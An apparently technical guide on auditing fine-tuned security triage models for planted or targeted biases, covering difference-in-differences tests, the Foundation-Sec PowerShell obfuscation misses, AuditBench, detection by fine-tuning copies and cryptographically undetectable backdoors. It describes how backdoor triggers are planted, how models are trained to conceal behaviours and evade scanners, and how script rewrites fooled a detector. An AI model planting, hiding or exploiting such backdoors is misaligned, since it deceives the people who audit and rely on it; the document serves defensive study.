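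Even with the right base, some difference is normal. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) found that training on neutral data also changed how often models mentioned certain names, though far less than training on biased data. A clean fine-tune shows how large these ordinary shifts are.

The model now in use matters for a different reason: the team has to decide whether to replace it. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied negative flips, which are cases that an old model gets right and its successor gets wrong. These occur even when the new model is better on average. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong, and a tester can calculate it separately for each source.

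Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that predict a flip when the right answer is unknown. On multiple-choice questions, which most resemble a triage verdict, the new model's confidence predicted flips best, but no signal was best for every task and update. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model. They studied ordinary updates, so their results may not hold for a planted bias.

### Subtracting the reference's gap

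Suppose a tester stages 50 attacks and gives each attack to four models twice, once under the backup account's name and once under a similar account's name. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Misses, backup account | Misses, similar account | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 45 (90%) | 6 (12%) | 78 points |
| Clean fine-tune | 7 (14%) | 5 (10%) | 4 points |
| Base model that calls everything malicious | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
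| Model now in use | 10 (20%) | 9 (18%) | 2 points |

The suspect model's gap minus the reference's gap is called the difference-in-differences. Economists use the same calculation to estimate the effect of a new law, by comparing the change in places that adopted it with the change elsewhere. For a targeted bias, the formula is:

difference-in-differences = (suspect's miss rate for the source − suspect's miss rate for other sources) − (reference's miss rate for the source − reference's miss rate for other sources)

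The suspect's gap exceeds the clean fine-tune's by (90 − 12) − (14 − 10) = 74 points. Any fine-tune on this task would probably have produced about 4 points of the suspect's gap, and the other 74 come from something specific to the suspect.

With the base model as the reference, the result is 78 points. This is just the suspect model's own gap, because the base model's gap is zero and subtracting it changes nothing, even though the calculation looks like a controlled comparison.

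The miss rates are more useful than the formula for deciding whether to switch. Replacing the current model with the suspect one would cut misses for the similar account from 18% to 12% but raise them for the backup account from 20% to 90%. The current model catches 40 of the 50 attacks under the backup account's name and the suspect model catches only five, so at least 35 of those 40 would be negative flips.

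The formula assumes that, without the suspected fault, fine-tuning would have changed both miss rates by the same number of points. That is doubtful when the rates are very different or close to 0% or 100%. For example, if a reference misses 10% of attacks under other names and 20% under Alice's, and the suspect misses 20% and 40%, the formula gives 10 points. Yet both models miss attacks under Alice's name twice as often as attacks under other names. The tester should report all four miss rates along with the result.

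A small result doesn't mean the model is safe either. The formula helps to find the cause of a bias, but the suspect model's own miss rates show how dangerous the bias is. If the clean fine-tune also missed 85% of the attacks under the backup account's name and 10% of the others, the difference-in-differences would be only 3 points, but the suspect model would still miss nine in ten attacks under that name.

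### When two references disagree

Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) give a real example from another field in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*. They found that models rely more on stereotypes when prompts contain mistakes typical of English learners. To see whether training on such prompts would help, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on them, and trained a clean fine-tune on the same prompts without the mistakes. The table shows results from a question-answering test on gender, where 0 means no stereotyping and 100 means the model always picks the stereotype.

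| Model | Correct English | English with mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.3 | 25.2 | +7.9 |
| Clean fine-tune | 16.0 | 29.8 | +13.9 |
| Fine-tune on mistakes | 23.0 | 19.0 | −4.0 |

Training on mistakes lowered the change by 11.9 points compared with the base model and by 17.9 points compared with the clean fine-tune. The gap is larger for the clean fine-tune because training on correct English had made the model more sensitive to mistakes. In a second test, on identifying which person a pronoun refers to, the improvement was statistically significant against the clean fine-tune but not against the base. Marcuzzi and colleagues consider the clean fine-tune the relevant comparison, since the base also lacks every other effect of fine-tuning.

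The table's separate scores also show that the model trained on mistakes was the most biased of the three on correct English, which can't be seen from the last column.

Marcuzzi and colleagues used a randomisation test to check whether such a difference could be due to chance, and the test also suits triage. For each attack, the tester calculates the effect of the name in the suspect model and in the reference. The tester then swaps the two models' values for a random half or so of the attacks, recalculates the average difference and repeats this 10,000 times by computer. The p-value is roughly the share of repeats with a difference at least as large as the real one. With 10,000 repeats, it can't fall below about 0.0001, so a tester who needs a threshold of 0.000025 for 2,000 sources has to run at least 40,000.

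A difference-in-differences combines the chance errors of two models. If those errors are unrelated and vary by similar amounts, the tester needs about twice as many attacks as for a single gap of the same size.

### Making a clean fine-tune

The clean fine-tune should differ from the suspect model only in the suspected fault. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' experiment, both fine-tunes used the same target answers, example order, settings and random seed.

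For a triage model, the right change to the data depends on the fault. If someone has labelled Alice's malicious alerts as benign, the tester corrects the labels. If the labels are right but the backup account has only harmless alerts, the tester can randomly swap account names among similar accounts. The training data then contains the same activity and verdicts, but the name no longer predicts the verdict. Deleting all the account's alerts is simpler, but it also removes much of what the model would have learned about backups, so the two models would differ in more than one way.

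A team that suspects no particular source can't make such a precise change. It can apply the random exchange to all names within each role, or train on records from a different period or organisation. It should then run the swap tests on the clean fine-tune too, because a model trained on the team's own history can easily have the same blind spot as the suspect model.

One clean fine-tune is rarely enough as a control, because chance affects training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated fine-tunes five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Three to five clean fine-tunes give the tester an idea of this spread.

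Five controls are too few to support a strong conclusion from rank alone. If the suspect were another run of the same recipe, it would still have the largest gap of the six models one time in six. The conclusion should depend on how far the suspect's gap lies outside the controls' range. A gap of 78 points is convincing when the controls' gaps are between 1 and 7 points, but a gap of 9 points is not.

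The base model also limits what a clean fine-tune can reveal. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models on each other's training data, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. If a bias is already in the base, it will probably appear in both the suspect and the clean fine-tune and largely cancel out in the formula. A model from another family, trained on the same alerts, is therefore a useful extra reference.

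### If the base is unknown or the data is secret

On model hubs, the uploader can state which base a model came from. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that this entry is optional and that nobody verifies it. It can be wrong through carelessness, for example when someone re-uploads another person's model.

A tester who suspects that a model was fine-tuned from a particular base can check by comparing their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending many varied prompts to the model, the suspected base and several unrelated models. If the model's predictions match those of the suspected base much more often than those of any unrelated model, it probably came from that base. When there are many candidate bases, the method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language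 Models* (2026) rules them out one by one. The resulting shortlist contains all the true ancestors on the original list with a chosen probability, for example 95%.

Similarity doesn't show which of two related models came first. To work that out, Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that a model gets better at predicting the examples it trained on, and that its descendants inherit the improvement. When they had the training examples, their method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a family of seven models. The method requires the probabilities each model gives to a set text and a list of the tasks used in fine-tuning. A customer who commissioned the fine-tune may have both, but someone who downloads a stranger's model usually lacks the list.

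If the search fails, the swap test still works, because it compares the suspect model with itself. The only loss is that the tester can't tell where the bias came from.

Secret training data is a bigger obstacle, since nobody outside the supplier can repeat the fine-tuning. The tester can instead fine-tune the same base on the team's own alerts, with checked labels and about the same number of examples. Other people's fine-tunes of that base for similar tasks can be further controls. The results of Itzhak and colleagues suggest that a shared base matters more than shared data, although they studied cognitive biases, not triage. These substitutes can show that a 78-point gap is abnormal, but they can't explain a 5-point gap, because they differ from the supplier's model in too many other ways. A customer with enough influence can ask the supplier to train the control and provide access to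 both models.

### Cisco's comparison of two models

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a released security model, Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training in computer security. Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco, compared it with Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows, were malicious. The harmless scripts contained the same suspicious commands as the malicious ones, so neither model could succeed just by looking for those commands.

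Foundation-Sec was right on all 148 scripts (74 pairs), and Llama was right on 141 (95.3%). The seven that Llama got wrong were harmless scripts that it flagged.

Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had caught, changing how they looked but not what they did.

| Kind of rewrite | Rewritten scripts | Foundation-Sec's misses | Llama's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a command's official short name, or calling it indirectly | 44 | 6 | 0 |
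| Putting a command or text together from pieces while the script runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Switching between capital and small letters, which PowerShell ignores | 63 | 9 | 0 |

This is a targeted bias towards a way of writing commands, and nobody planted it. According to a Cisco blog post, Foundation-Sec's training covered security in general, not classifying PowerShell scripts. A team that compared only accuracy would have chosen Foundation-Sec without seeing its misses.

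The counts are small. Four rewrites account for 16 of the 19 misses. Fetterman tried each of them on only four scripts, and Foundation-Sec missed all four each time. The Wilson interval for the miss rate on each rewrite runs from 51% to 100%. When only one model fails on all four scripts, the difference isn't significant (p = 0.125). All 19 misses together are very unlikely to be due to chance, although some probably come from the same original scripts and so aren't independent. Fetterman treats the misses as examples that deserve more testing, not as an estimate of how often attackers would succeed.

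Llama's zeros should also be read with some caution. It was more likely to call scripts malicious, as its false alarms show, and its average margin in favour of "malicious" on the malicious scripts was 8.15, against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. All the rewritten scripts were malicious, so a model that flags anything oddly written would also have missed none. Rewriting the harmless scripts in the same ways would show whether Llama was detecting the attacks or just the odd style.

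Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference causes another problem. Fetterman calls it the base model, but according to Weerawardhena and colleagues, Cisco started from the plain Llama 3.1, trained it on security texts, and then taught it to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the same plain model after Meta's own instruction training. The misses could therefore come from Cisco's security texts or from its instruction training. To separate the two, Cisco could give the plain Llama the same instruction training without the security texts, which would be a clean fine-tune in the sense used here.

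### Why a better prompt did not fix it

A security team might try to repair such a model by changing its instructions. Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge a script by its overall purpose instead of by single commands. It then caught all four scripts that used the short name of a download command, but it began to miss disguised versions of another command. On 43 scripts with changed capitals, its misses rose from 5 to 12, while Llama still missed none.

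A tester who reran only the failed cases would have concluded that the problem was solved. After any change to the prompt, the team has to repeat the whole suite, including the cases the model passed before.

### Choosing what to test first

Fetterman also tried two methods for finding the weak spots before writing any disguised scripts. Both compare the two models on ordinary malicious scripts, grouped by the suspicious command they contain.

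The first uses a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates one quantity from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Earlier experiments showed that a few components in one layer of the model carry much of the evidence that a script is malicious. Fetterman trained the probe on Llama's activations just before the next layer to predict how much each of four such components contributes. On 206 scripts, its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.80 to 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

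The tester then applies the same probe to both models and compares the average readings for each command. Large differences show where the security training changed the model most, so the tester puts those commands at the top of the list. The method is too imprecise to rank individual scripts. When Fetterman used the probe on Llama to predict how much Foundation-Sec depends on those components for each script, the correlation was only 0.41.

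The second method, the indicator-token sign test, replaces the model's internal representation of a suspicious command (the indicator) with a neutral average and measures how the "malicious" score changes. A fall means the command had been making the script look malicious, and a rise means it had been making the script look harmless. For one download command, Llama's score fell by 1.60 on average, while Foundation-Sec's rose by 1.13, so the command's effect had changed sign. Foundation-Sec missed this command's short name four times out of four.

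Fetterman presents this as a correct prediction, but it is weak evidence for the method. Foundation-Sec had at least one miss in four of the seven command groups, so picking a group at random would have found one with a miss more than half the time. The test also did not flag the groups that produced the other 15 misses. It can help a team decide where to start, but a command that passes it still needs testing.

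Nobody has tried the sign test on account names, although adapting it is simple. The tester would neutralise the backup account's name in both models and compare how much the score for "malicious" changes. If it rises sharply in the suspect model but hardly moves in the reference, the suspect model has learned to treat the name as a sign of safety. A team without access to the model's internals could replace the name with a neutral entry in the text and compare the answer probabilities.

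### Comparing hidden states

Before using the probe, someone has to find the right place in the model. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more general comparison. It uses hidden states, the activations that represent text inside a model, to check whether fine-tuning has moved the model's representation of a group of people closer to its representations of unpleasant ideas.

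It starts with 50 neutral sentences about each group, such as a statement that its members go to the park, and 100 positive and 100 negative sentences about other things. Fine-tuning can rearrange a model's whole internal space, so the raw numbers of two models aren't comparable. Jeliński and colleagues therefore describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences. This is like giving a town's position by its distances from known cities, which works even on maps with different grids. They then calculate two figures:

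group's score = closeness to the positive sentences − closeness to the negative sentences

bias shift = group's score in the suspect model − group's score in the reference

A negative shift means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences, which the researchers interpret as more bias.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model on harmless data and on partly harmful data, then blended the resulting models to get different degrees of bias. They compared the bias shift with the change in results on three tests of the models' actual answers. The two measures were significantly correlated in 15 of the 18 comparisons, which covered three models, three tests and two ways of fine-tuning. The strongest correlation was −0.84, negative because the shift falls as bias rises.

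The method scored between 0.65 and 0.99 at detecting models with increased bias, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It took about three minutes per model, while testing the models' answers took between nine minutes and two and a half hours.

The method was less consistent with LoRA adapters. For Gemma, the smallest of the three models, two of the three correlations disappeared with adapters. Two Gemma versions trained on the same data also differed more than two trained on different data, when they should have differed less. On Llama, versions trained on the same data differed about one-eighth as much as versions trained on different data.

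A tester who doesn't have the suspect model's base can use another fine-tune of that base as the reference. When the researchers did this with an adapter fine-tune, the correlation held in 8 of 9 comparisons.

For targeted bias, the main limitation is that the method can't identify which groups are affected. It works at the level of the whole model, and the researchers produced the bias with broadly harmful data. In a follow-up with 21 separately trained Llama models, the shift changed abruptly when the share of harmful data rose from 0% to 10%, then barely tracked further increases. The method can therefore detect that biased training took place, but not how much. Ten per cent, or over 800 examples, was the lowest nonzero share they tested. A planted bias may need only a few dozen examples, all about one account, and might leave a much smaller trace.

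A security team could replace the groups with account names, and the positive and negative sentences with descriptions of routine work and break-ins. The team would need to test that version on models with a known bias. The comparison also requires the hidden states of both models, so the team can't use it on a model it rents as a service. Jeliński and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to keep the shift small without making its answers less biased.

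## Looking for a bias nobody has guessed

An inventory sweep, like the one run on the ToxScreen models, tries one known name at a time. It misses a bias that needs two conditions together, such as the backup account and a Sunday. It also misses a bias triggered by a date, a writing style or a string that appears nowhere in the organisation's records.

### Counting the combinations

Two thousand sources and 50 alert types make 100,000 combinations. Suppose the model is biased only for one source and one alert type, and the tester runs ten attacks of random types for each source. The chance that at least one of the biased source's ten attacks is of the affected type is 18%, and even if the model misses that attack, a single miss looks like an ordinary error.

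The tester can cover all 100,000 combinations by dropping each one as soon as the model catches an attack. The first round tries one attack on each combination and, at a normal miss rate of 10%, leaves about 10,000. The tester tries a new attack on each of those, drops the ones the model catches, and repeats. Five rounds take about 111,000 runs and leave about one combination that survives by chance, without any bias. A combination that the model always misses survives every round, but one that it misses 40% of the time has only a 1% chance of surviving. Some alert types may also be hard for the model regardless of source. If it misses half of all attacks of one type, about 60 combinations of that type survive, so the tester should check whether the model misses that type as often when it comes from other sources.

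Alerts often name two sources, such as a user and a host. The 2,000 sources form 1,999,000 pairs, and testing them by the same method would take about 2.2 million runs. Adding the 50 alert types gives about 100 million combinations, more than most teams can test.

Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which means a test set contains every combination of two values at least once. The set can be small because each test covers many combinations. Suppose an alert has eight fields and the tester sorts each field's values into ten groups. That gives 100 million possible alerts but only 2,800 combinations of two values, and 121 well-chosen alerts cover them all. According to NIST, the size of a pairwise set grows with the square of the number of values per field but only with the logarithm of the number of fields. NIST therefore advises using fewer than about ten values per field.

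One test per combination is enough for ordinary software, which fails every time the conditions are met. A triage model also misses attacks by chance, so the tester has to build the test set several times, using different attacks each time. Twenty sets take 2,420 runs. If the tester flags every combination with misses in at least half its runs, an unbiased model with a 10% miss rate has about a 2% chance of producing any flag.

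The test's weakness is that grouping hides a bias about a single person. If Alice is one of 200 people in her group, only about one in 200 of the group's alerts names her, so the test cannot find a bias about Alice on Sundays, though it can find one about backup accounts on Sundays.

It can also miss a bias that needs three or more conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions caused most software failures in its studies, and that nearly all involved six or fewer. Those faults were accidental, but an attacker can design a bias that requires more. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted triggers that required up to ten strings at once, and trained the models to behave normally when any string was missing.

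### Dates, writing styles and unlisted strings

Some conditions have no natural list, but a tester can still vary them.

| Condition | Example | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The model ignores attacks from 2028 on | Run the same attacks with a date in each of the next 60 months |
| Writing style | The model trusts reports phrased like one supplier's | Have a language model rewrite each alert in 20 styles, then check that the facts are unchanged |
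| Unlisted string | The model trusts a product that the company doesn't own yet | Insert names from public product lists, common file paths and random strings |

Dates are the easiest triggers to test. If a hidden behaviour started in a certain year, as in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, it would show up once the test dates reached that year. The tester has to change every timestamp in the alert, and the system date if the model sees it.

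Style triggers work, though less cleanly than fixed strings. Kaneko tested three published types on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 10,000 poisoned examples each.

| Trigger | Behaviour appears with the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A certain sentence structure | 84% | 12% |
| A certain writing style | 76% | 18% |
| A statistical pattern across many words | 89% | 9% |

The last column shows backdoors going off in 9–18% of ordinary cases. That raises the general miss rate, so the team may notice a problem before it knows what the problem is.

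A search for an unlisted trigger string can sometimes succeed without an exact match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker can train a model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that triggers trained this way may evade even a Microsoft scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model itself.

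### Red-teaming without a list

Open-ended red-teaming starts from a guess about what could be wrong rather than from a list of names. Suppose a company is testing a triage model whose supplier also sells remote maintenance software.

To form hypotheses, the tester asks what the model decides and who would gain if it wrongly labelled something "benign". The supplier would gain if the model never flagged its own software, and an intruder would if the model ignored a certain tool. A bias can also arise without benefiting anyone, so the tester should ask what almost always appeared in harmless alerts during training. Each hypothesis should name a condition and predict an effect, for example that the model misses more attacks when they use the supplier's software at night.

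CrowdStrike found its trigger words for DeepSeek-R1 by starting from topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. A guess like this can be useful even if nobody planted the bias on purpose.

To generate varied cases, the tester writes attacks and chooses their other features at random, such as the software involved, the hour, the language, the log format and whether the text mentions a support ticket. Each feature has to be chosen independently. If every night-time alert concerns a server, the tester can't tell whether the model is reacting to the hour or the server. A language model can write the variants, but a person should check a sample, because if a variant no longer describes an attack, a model that correctly dismisses it will appear to have missed one.

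To find clusters of errors, the tester counts the misses for each feature and each pair of features. A decision tree can automate this by repeatedly splitting the cases by the feature that best separates misses from catches. The tester also reads the missed alerts, since they may share something that nobody recorded as a feature.

Suppose there are 2,000 attacks and 30 features, each present in about 9% of the attacks. Any two features then occur together in about 16 attacks. Six misses in those 16 would be far above a normal miss rate of 10%, but with 435 pairs of features, chance alone would produce one or two pairs with results at least that bad.

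The tester therefore writes 50 new attacks to confirm the finding on fresh cases, and gives the model four versions of each. The numbers here are invented.

| Version | Misses in 50 attacks |
|---|---|
| Neither condition | 5 |
| Supplier's software only | 6 |
| Night only | 5 |
| Supplier's software at night | 40 |

This result would show that the bias appears only when both conditions are present. The tester chose the comparison in advance, so it needs no correction for the 435 pairs searched earlier. If the cluster disappears in the new attacks, it was probably due to chance.

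The method can find only biases that involve the features the tester varies. If no hypothesis leads the tester to include Sundays, the method will miss a bias tied to Sundays, no matter how many cases the language model writes.

### How well automated investigators do

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such open-ended searches succeed when an AI agent runs them. It used 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour appears in four versions, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

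The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most runs, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
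| Automatically generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automatically generated openings that the model's answers must start with | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a standard set of stress tests | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the automatic inputs. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had to write its own texts for the model to continue, it never used the tool. Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read the stress-test results asked the model about a third as many questions as those with chat only, and in half of these runs the agent used its questions to check ideas taken from the tests. The agent was a small model, so a stronger one might need less help.

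Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. The easiest models to investigate were those trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing, where the success rate averaged 51.3% across all tools. The average fell to 22.2% for models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. A triage model learns from example alerts and verdicts, so the results for example conversations are probably the better guide for testing one.

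Only a few of the 14 behaviours depend on a narrow condition. In the one closest to a targeted bias, the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and tools that examine the model's internals didn't help. But when a tool made the model write user messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. On the model versions with the weaker training against confessing, the agent followed this up and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

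A security team could try the same method by asking a triage model to write typical alerts and checking which names keep appearing. Nobody has tested this on triage models, and it can't work if the model can output only a verdict. AuditBench also provides little evidence about rare poisoned examples, because half the examples for its models trained on conversations showed the hidden behaviour.

### Fine-tuning a copy to expose the behaviour

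Further training can make a hidden behaviour easier to see. The tester trains a copy, so the suspect model itself stays unchanged.

**Introspection adapters** make a model describe what it has learned. For *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of models from the same base to have known behaviours. They then trained one LoRA adapter that makes each of those models describe its own behaviour, and added it to new suspect models. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

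The adapter also tends to report behaviours that the model doesn't have, especially ones from the adapter's own training. And it may describe a behaviour without naming its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter could report that the models obeyed harmful requests, but it didn't mention the cipher. The researchers attribute this to the cipher's name having appeared only in the users' messages. Alice's name likewise appears only in the input of triage data, so an adapter might report that a model dismisses real attacks without mentioning Alice.

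**Activation-matched fine-tuning** helps identify inputs worth inspecting. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and ranks those prompts by how much the models' activations differ.

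The researchers tried this on 12 models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts on each. One model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. For that model, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, although the topic alone did not trigger the behaviour.

Another model was biased towards redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and similar prompts that did not trigger the bias scored 3.7 above. A tester could therefore find a clue to the bias without trying the exact combination.

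The method did poorly on suspected political censorship in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, where neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues also don't expect it to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts, because such a string has no related topics to point to it. They deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups near the triggers, so the results look somewhat better than those of a blind search would.

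The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the original model's. This pushed the Harry Potter group down to between 9th and 86th place, but the backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time instead of always. They tested this on only one backdoor.

For triage, the ordinary prompts may include the backup account's harmless alerts, but not attacks under its name paired with the suspect's verdicts. Training on those would teach the copy the bias too, and the difference would disappear. The ranking prompts, however, should include attacks under many names.

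**Limited-parameter fine-tuning** tests for a suspected behaviour when the trigger is unknown. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on open examples of the behaviour but update only a small random share of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation should start to show it everywhere sooner than a model that doesn't.

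Researchers trained five models that misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when told that nobody would review their answers. Each had a control that never misbehaved. Using ten prompting tricks, the researchers could not distinguish the models from their controls. After training on 450 examples with 5% of the weights, all five showed their behaviour more strongly than the controls did.

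In a harder version, the researchers had no controls and compared how each model responded to five sets of examples. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour best. The fifth, which left tasks unfinished, hardly learned even its own.

The method also worked on a released model, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion weights, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training only 5% of the adapter's weights produced this behaviour at 64% of the level that full training reached. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large search had ever found in the model.

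The share of weights matters a great deal, because no model learns anything if it is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also never reveals the trigger.

Security testers have one advantage here, because they know which behaviour to look for. They could train copies of the suspect model and several clean fine-tunes on attacks labelled "benign", and see whether the suspect starts dismissing other attacks sooner than the clean models do. The difference may be small, since every triage model already labels harmless alerts "benign". Testers should first check the method on models with a planted bias.

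### Backdoors that no query can find

All these searches can fail, and testing a model's answers provably cannot find some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells customers a small change to their application, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

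The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a check to the model that changes the answer if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Otherwise the model works normally. A tester without the key can't produce a valid signature, so however many queries they can feasibly make, they won't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some working examples doesn't help them make new ones.

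The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The theorem also assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power and sees only the model's answers. Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check, which this construction isn't designed to hide.

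Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who sees all the weights and training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden covers simple networks with one hidden layer, not language models, and assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, are hard to solve.

Ordinary poisoned models may still be detectable despite both results. The theorem shows only that an attacker who controls the model can build a backdoor of this kind. The inputs that trigger it must also be extremely rare, whereas a bias about Alice affects every alert with her name, and a tester can type that name. Data poisoning also gives an attacker much less power than direct control of the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable.

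In a related result, Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison the labels cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn for a defender with as many labelled examples. If training on labelled examples teaches a model the rule, the defender can run the same training and learn it too.

In an experiment with lists of 16 numbers, the attacker's models followed a secret rule with 86–94% accuracy when it depended on a single position in the list, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions with a secret key, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, which is chance. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new lists.

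Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor, so it leaves the hardest part of the search unsolved. A security team might get these examples from an incident in which the model dismissed several real attacks. Before such an incident, the team has to find the first example by testing.

Later work strengthens the theory for attackers who control the whole model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to testers who can read the weights, and to language models. The extension requires the honest training process to end with obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it functions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as far from practical, and studies backdoors that would stay hidden from a tester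 with unlimited computing power.

Further training may not remove a cryptographic backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that standard training no longer changes it, although a team that tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it learned nothing. They suggest asking the supplier for a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. Such proofs take far more computing than the training, and they help only if the customer specifies the training. A team that buys a finished triage model because it lacks the expertise to train one can rarely do that.

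## Reading the change in the weights and activations

A poisoned fine-tune carries its bias in the weights even when nobody types the trigger. In model diffing, a tester who has both the suspect model and its base subtracts one from the other and studies the difference. Fetterman's probe of Cisco's model took a similar approach, but it started from commands that Fetterman had picked. Newer methods produce a ranked list of words without needing preselected commands. If Alice's name were near the top of that list, the tester would know which swap test to run next.

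### From a weight difference to a list of words

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, large tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The hidden state is one of these lists, and each layer in turn adds something to it. The tester takes the matrices that do the adding and subtracts:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

The result has millions of entries, most of them tiny, and nobody can read it directly. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits it into a sum of simple parts, strongest first:

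ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part adds a direction *u* to the hidden state, with strength σ, when the input to the matrix resembles a pattern *v*. These patterns and directions are the singular vectors. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the strongest directions correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. In released chat models, the directions indicated training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator.

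The next step turns a direction into words. A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model stores a list of numbers for each one. It chooses its next token by multiplying the hidden state with each list, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The tester does the same with *u*. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic, here with *u* = (0.8, 0.6):

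| Token | Its numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| whale | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02 |
| ship | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50 |
| tax | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.24 + 0.06 = −0.18 |

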